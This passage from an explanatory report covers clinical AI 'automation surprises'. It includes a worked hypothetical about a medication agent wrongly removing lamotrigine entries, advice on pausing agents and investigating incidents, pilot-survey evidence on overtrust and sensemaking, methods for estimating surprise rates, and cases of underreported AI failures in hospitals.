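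Being able to override or stop a system is not the same as approving each action beforehand, and it depends on the overseer knowing what the system is doing. The doctor could have had a working stop button on Tuesday evening but no reason to press it, because they didn't know the system was acting.

For some hospitals, these duties will start later than August 2028 or may never apply to a particular system. The act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit some of the act's requirements. Its decision could affect Articles 12, 14 and 19 for medical devices, but it cannot limit Article 26.

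The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the rules on medical devices and amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act. If medical devices moved to Section B of that list, most of the Act, including these four articles, would no longer apply to them directly.

Six months of logs is not enough to trace some clinical surprises. If an agent fails to book a scan that a patient needs in a year, nobody will miss the scan until it is due, and by then a hospital that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the evidence. The hospital should keep logs for longer than the longest follow-up interval the agent handles, with some extra time for people to notice that something is missing.

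## Investigating a surprise and counting how often they happen

When someone discovers a surprise, the log can usually wait an hour. The patient may still be taking the wrong dose, and the software may do the same thing again tonight. A sensible order of work is:

1. Check the patient, and deal with anything that could cause harm now.
2. Pause the function if it might act again.
3. Find other patients whom the same behaviour has affected.
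4. Rebuild the sequence of events.
5. Establish what each person expected.
6. Find where those expectations differed from what the software did.
7. Correct the cause and tell everyone affected.

Nobody has tested this order in a trial. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published procedure, adapted from conferences where surgeons, without blaming individuals, review cases that went badly. It runs from detecting an event, through completing a standard form and preserving evidence, to a review by several professions and a check that someone made the correction.

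They tried their classification on five illustrative cases of unsafe medication advice from language models, and two reviewers agreed on every point. Both reviewers helped write the paper, so we don't yet know whether others would agree. In all five cases the software only gave advice, so the form has a field for what a safe output would have been but none for what the clinician expected the software to do. A clinic that uses the form for surprises needs to add that field.

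### An unrequested medication change

Suppose that in August Dr Shah's clinic lets its medication agent remove duplicate entries from patients' lists overnight. One patient takes 125 mg of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, twice a day, as one 100 mg tablet and one 25 mg tablet. Her list has an entry for each strength. On Monday 21 September, she phones to ask why the pharmacy has stopped giving her the small tablets. Dr Lind, the duty doctor, opens her record and finds only the 100 mg entry, although no doctor has changed her dose.

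Dr Lind asks whether she has had any seizures. She hasn't, but she ran out of the small tablets on Saturday and has been taking too little since. He arranges for her to collect more that afternoon and asks her epilepsy clinic whether she should stop driving for a while. He does this before turning to the list because correcting it would not have got her any tablets.

The agent tidies the lists at 2 am, so the clinic has until then to pause it. The medical director stops the removal of duplicates but leaves the agent's other functions running. Before anyone calls the vendor, a member of staff saves copies of the log and the settings, since an engineer may change them while trying to help.

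The clinic looks up all 140 entries that the agent has removed as duplicates since the function went live, because a search limited to patients on lamotrigine would miss most of the errors. A pharmacist compares each entry with the patient's prescriptions, starting with the most dangerous drugs. She finds that five patients, including the one who phoned, were taking two strengths of the same drug together. Two of the five have already collected an incomplete prescription.

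For the patient who phoned, the sequence is short:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August | The medical director switches on the removal of duplicates |
| 7 September | The agent removes lamotrigine 25 mg as a duplicate of lamotrigine 100 mg |
| 16 September | The patient collects her prescription without the 25 mg tablets |
| 19 September | Her old 25 mg tablets run out |
| 21 September | She phones, and Dr Lind finds that the entry is missing |

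The detection delay was 14 days. The patient noticed the missing tablets after nine days, but she did not know that the record was wrong and could not correct it.

The investigator should ask people what they expected before showing them this table, and should ask them one at a time. Once people know how a story ended, they find it hard to remember what they believed in the middle of it. Here are the answers:

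| Person | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Medical director | The agent would remove only exact copies of an entry |
| Vendor's engineer | The clinic wanted one entry for each drug |
| Dr Shah | The agent would ask a doctor before removing anything |
| Pharmacist at the patient's pharmacy | A doctor had stopped the 25 mg tablets |
| Patient | The pharmacy had run out and would send them later |

All of these beliefs were reasonable, and the software worked as the vendor intended. The two mismatches were over what "duplicate" means and whether a doctor approves each removal. By the earlier test for classifying surprises, the removal was unauthorised because the medical director had agreed only to the removal of exact copies.

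The clinic changes the rule so that the agent proposes removals only when the drug, strength and instructions are identical. A doctor must approve each removal. The clinic also adds a patient with two tablet strengths to its tests. A doctor checks each of the five missing entries before restoring it, in case a specialist has changed the dose in the meantime. The clinic then tells the five patients, their pharmacies, its doctors and the vendor, whose other customers may have the same rule.

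Mui and colleagues recommend giving each correction an owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan, and choosing reviewers who are independent of the vendor and the AI system's developers. In a small clinic, the reviewers should also be independent of whoever switched the function on, so someone other than the medical director should lead this review. If the log had been missing, Mui and colleagues would still have the clinic finish the review and treat the missing log as another problem to fix.

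### What a pause needs

The medical director could stop the agent that afternoon because the clinic had prepared to do so. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lists what a hospital should decide in advance for each agent: what triggers an automatic pause, who has the authority to pause and restart it, how staff will do the work while it is paused, and how often to test these arrangements.

The guide recommends that clinical and informatics staff set the triggers together rather than leave them to the vendor. One trigger might pause software that requests insurers' approval if an insurer's approval rate moves far from its usual level. Such triggers would have missed both the duplicate rule and the rule that sent a few messages every evening, so the clinic needed a person who could act on a single phone call.

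That person should be identified by name and have a deputy on every shift. Pausing an agent should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause usually disrupts some work, while restarting too soon may harm someone. For instance, a night nurse could have authority to pause the agent, while only the medical director could restart it.

Pausing can also cause harm. If the clinic had paused the whole agent, nobody would have updated the lists from that day's hospital letters, and a patient might have kept taking a drug that the hospital had stopped. The manual fallback therefore needs enough staff. If 30 letters arrive each day and each takes five minutes, the work takes two and a half hours a day. Staff also need a list of the tasks the agent had started but not finished.

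The guide recommends at least one tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a pause and carry out the fallback. According to the guide, this should uncover problems such as a pause that doesn't reach every part of the system, or a fallback that depends on a role nobody covers at weekends. Staff will probably find the weekend gap by talking, but they could easily miss an incomplete pause. To check for that, the clinic should press the pause switch in a test copy of the system, wait for the next scheduled run, and confirm that nothing changed.

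An agent can be restarted with fewer powers than it had before. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes non-binding guidance from October 2026 under which an agent earns clinical authority through evidence and keeps it by performing well. The restart here fits that guidance, since the agent can now propose removals but no longer make them.

### Two accounts of why people are surprised

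Investigators' recommendations depend partly on what they think causes surprises. *Models of Automation Surprise* compares two models, one from each of the camps that Dekker describes. The models can be called the overtrust account and the sensemaking account.

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the overtrust account in 2010. When automation runs for a long time without visibly failing, people come to rely on it and pay it less and less attention, sometimes without realising. The account assumes there is a right amount of attention and that the person who was surprised paid less. The remedies, mainly training, aim to make users less prone to complacency.

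In the sensemaking account, which Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed in 2016, people interpret what they see based on what they already believe is happening, and can overlook signs that don't fit. They are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to overlook. They must then work out a new explanation, often from ambiguous or conflicting information and while doing something else. The remedies include practice with ambiguous situations and designs that help people understand the situation correctly from the start.

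The sensemaking account fits the lamotrigine event better than the overtrust account, because Dr Shah had no sign that there was anything to check. An investigator who favoured the overtrust account would ask why she had not checked her patients' lists, and might recommend a monthly check and training on complacency. One who favoured the sensemaking account would ask why a missing entry had looked normal to everyone who saw it, and would recommend changing the rule and showing removed drugs on the list. Overtrust would be a large part of the explanation if the agent had listed its removals every morning and Dr Shah had stopped reading after the first fifty harmless ones, although improving that list might still be a better remedy than training.

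### What the Dutch survey can settle

The main attempt to decide between the accounts uses the Dutch survey of airline pilots. When asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 pilots described an event. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year, but one serious enough to report only every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

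*Models of Automation Surprise* draws three predictions from the overtrust account: a surprise should reduce trust, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal it, and pilots should blame overtrust and poor awareness of the situation. But 59 per cent of the pilots said their trust had not changed, and only 9 per cent reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale. Eighty-nine per cent had discovered the surprise themselves, while 7 per cent learned of it from an alerting system and 5 per cent from the other pilot, and few blamed overtrust. The paper concludes that surprises come from complex systems and interfaces, and rarely from individuals performing badly.

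That conclusion may be right, but the survey supports it only weakly. Pilots can't report surprises that nobody noticed, and inattention is most likely to have played a part in those. The 89 per cent figure therefore describes only how pilots discovered the surprises they remember. The paper acknowledges that people may better remember problems they resolved themselves.

The result on trust may also reflect the pilots' experience. Half of them had flown more than 7,500 hours, and at three surprises a year most would already have had many. They would learn little new about the automation from one more. A doctor in her first month with an agent might react differently.

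The figures on causes have a more basic problem. Pilots could choose several causes, and gave 315 for the 180 events. The paper reports system malfunction, wrong input and lack of knowledge as shares of the events, but overtrust (12 per cent) and poor awareness (8 per cent) as shares of all the causes given. On the same basis as the others, overtrust comes to 21 per cent and poor awareness to 14 per cent:

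| Cause | Share of the 180 events |
|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% |
| Too much trust | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge about the system | 19% |
| Poor awareness of the situation | 14% |

Pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. The case for the sensemaking account depends on the paper counting "system malfunction" as poor understanding, although nobody checked the events. The paper gets some support from a separate question, in which pilots rated how often each factor contributes to surprises in general on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge scored 3.1 and overtrust 2.9. The gap is small, and people may not be good judges of their own complacency.

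The two accounts are also less opposed than the test makes them seem. Parasuraman and Manzey built their model to explain complacency and automation bias, not automation surprise. An investigator can use both accounts by asking what a person could have seen and how often they looked.

### Experience and understanding

Lack of understanding is easier to study by testing what people know than by asking them what went wrong. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected (*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*). Each questionnaire covered three of five events, and 178 questionnaires were usable.

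Pilots were best at explaining why an aircraft turned too late and flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway. Of those asked about this, 83 per cent gave only correct explanations, probably because a pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake. About half could explain why an aircraft did not turn just after takeoff, or why one did not level off after a change of target altitude. Only 29 per cent could explain why an aircraft did not follow a change of runway, and only 21 per cent could explain why one missed an altitude restriction on the way down. In both cases, the flight computer used data and calculations that pilots can't see.

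Pilots with more years, flight hours or time in automated aircraft gave no better explanations, and it made no difference where they had learned about automation. Pilots who considered the flight computer more predictable did give better explanations, perhaps because a system seems predictable to people who understand it. But experienced pilots had fewer surprises in the Dutch survey, so they may learn what the automation usually does without learning why.

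A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that its longest-serving doctors understand an agent best. Mauro and colleagues suggest teaching pilots four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The study did not test whether this works, but the same points would describe the duplicate rule well. The rule deletes entries from the medication list, compares drug names but not strengths, aims for one entry per drug, and notifies nobody when it has finished. A doctor who read this description in August would probably have objected to the rule.

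### Measuring surprises in a clinic

An investigation explains one event, but a clinic also needs to know whether surprises are becoming more or less common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates the causal analysis of single incidents from the search for patterns across many, and considers the analysis of AI incidents to be at an early stage. A clinic can start with four measures:

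| Measure | Result for the duplicate rule |
|---|---|
| Surprises per 1,000 actions | 5 in 140 removals, or 36 per 1,000 |
| Detection delay | 14 days for the patient who phoned |
| Who discovered them | A patient found one, and the pharmacist's search found four |
| Share reversed | All five in the record, but only three before a patient collected an incomplete prescription |

The delay before a surprise is discovered is best read alongside who discovered it, because if patients find most surprises, the clinic's own checks aren't working, even if the delays are short. Surprises found in a search need a separate count, because one thorough search can uncover months of old events. For reversals, the useful figure is the share of actions that the clinic reversed before anyone relied on them.

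The rate needs the most care because staff may not report every surprise. Suppose the agent took 12,000 actions of all kinds between July and September, and staff reported three surprises, or 0.25 per 1,000 actions. If staff report only one surprise in five, there were 15, and the rate is 1.25 per 1,000. One in five was the proportion for the duplicate rule, where a single phone call led to the discovery of four more wrong removals. It also fits the Dutch survey, in which pilots had between three and nine surprises for each one serious enough to report.

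Even 1.25 per 1,000 is misleadingly low. The rate for removals was 36 per 1,000, but most of the 12,000 actions were probably things like filing a letter, which rarely surprise anyone. A clinic should calculate a separate rate for each type of action. For surprises about actions the agent failed to take, it should divide by the number of times the agent should have acted.

Small numbers also vary by chance. Even if staff reported every surprise, three in 12,000 actions would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.73 per 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Six reports in the next quarter would not show that the true rate had risen.

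A clinic that has recorded no surprises may still have a surprise rate above zero. If one action in every 1,000 causes a surprise, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 actions is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. After 3,000 actions without a surprise, a clinic can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per 1,000. Dividing three by the number of actions gives this limit approximately. If only one surprise in five comes to light, the limit rises to about 5 per 1,000. These calculations treat surprises as independent, but a single bad rule can cause several, so the real uncertainty is greater.

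To find out how many surprises go unreported, the clinic can pick actions at random and ask the responsible clinician, "Did you know about this?" At 1.25 surprises per 1,000 actions, it would have to ask about 800 actions, on average, to find one surprise, and clinicians would soon stop answering. Sampling only risky actions, such as changes to medication lists, makes more sense.

### What incident reports miss

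Reporting of ordinary patient harm gives a first idea of how many surprises go unreported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general, traced known cases of harm back to the hospitals where they happened. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 per cent of 266 events were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16 per cent. The most common reason was that staff didn't regard the event as harm. Staff will dismiss harmless surprises for that reason even more often, so a reporting rate of one in five could be optimistic.

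Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they also reported only five of the 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report externally.

Data on clinical AI are even scarcer. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened a reporting channel for AI errors and pointed out that no central system tracks them in health care. It had surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 per cent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35 per cent were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, which limits what they can report. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient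 Safety Reporting* (2026) describes health systems adding a way to flag AI involvement in their safety reports, which should at least make such events easier to find and count.

Existing reports are hard to turn into rates. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of reports on machine-learning devices in which 16 per cent described harm and 4 per cent near misses. Near misses are normally much more common than harm, so most of them probably went unreported. Nobody knows how often the devices were used, either. Murray, Yazdany and Chen (2025) used clinicians' feedback on AI scribes in a large American hospital system to identify safety risks, especially errors about medication and treatment, but concluded that finding out how common these are needs further study.

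A study's findings also depend on its source of data. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes ten weeks of live use at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. There were 12 patient safety reports, seven in the group with AI advice and five in the group without it, and the advice had not created a new risk in any of them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite another study, in which reviewers read the records of 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics. The reviewers judged the AI system's recommendations actively harmful in 115 visits, and 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. The studies may not be directly comparable, and a later trial with 9,691 patients reported no serious adverse events related to the AI system. Still, a clinic that relied on safety reports alone could easily miss a problem that affects one visit in 13.

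Researchers often don't look for these surprises. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that only two of the studies it covered (18 per cent) had planned in advance how to monitor adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it.

### Live monitoring at Canvas Medical

Some of the most detailed results from live use come from Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and funded the study. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments that clinicians sent between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79 per cent of the comments in September to 30 per cent in December, while positive comments rose from 14 to 45 per cent.

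These percentages show the share of comments that reported errors, not how often the software made them. Suppose clinicians sent 11 error reports and three other comments in one month, then 11 error reports and 26 other comments in a later month. The share of errors would fall from 79 to 30 per cent even if the software made as many errors as before. The researchers also link particular repairs to fewer complaints of the same kind, which is better evidence of improvement. But they don't report how many actions Hyperscribe took each month, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the comments.

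The team recorded an outcome as "customer education" when Hyperscribe had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. In their example, a clinician expected the software to fill in a field that needs a manual trigger. This is an automation surprise, though the team doesn't call it one. Seven of the 19 outcomes they list by theme were of this kind. A hospital could count such cases in its own help-desk records, but a less one-sided label would be better, since the remedy may be to change the software.

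### A failure that nobody had to report

Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used software called Sentri7 to detect staff who steal drugs. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a nurse anaesthetist who took leftover fentanyl from March to June 2025 and was taking it daily by the end. The software raised no alarm, but colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. An audit then found about five times when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs.

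In this case, an expected action never happened, and nobody noticed for up to four months. The cause is unclear. The state nursing board wrote that the software was in an "initial learning phase", but a vendor executive said it has no such phase. One outside expert suspected user error, and another suggested that such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

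American hospitals must report stolen drugs, but they don't have to tell anyone that monitoring software failed to detect the theft. This case became public because the state released the nurse's disciplinary order. The hospital and the vendor declined to discuss the case, and two state agencies said they had no other documents about the software's failure.
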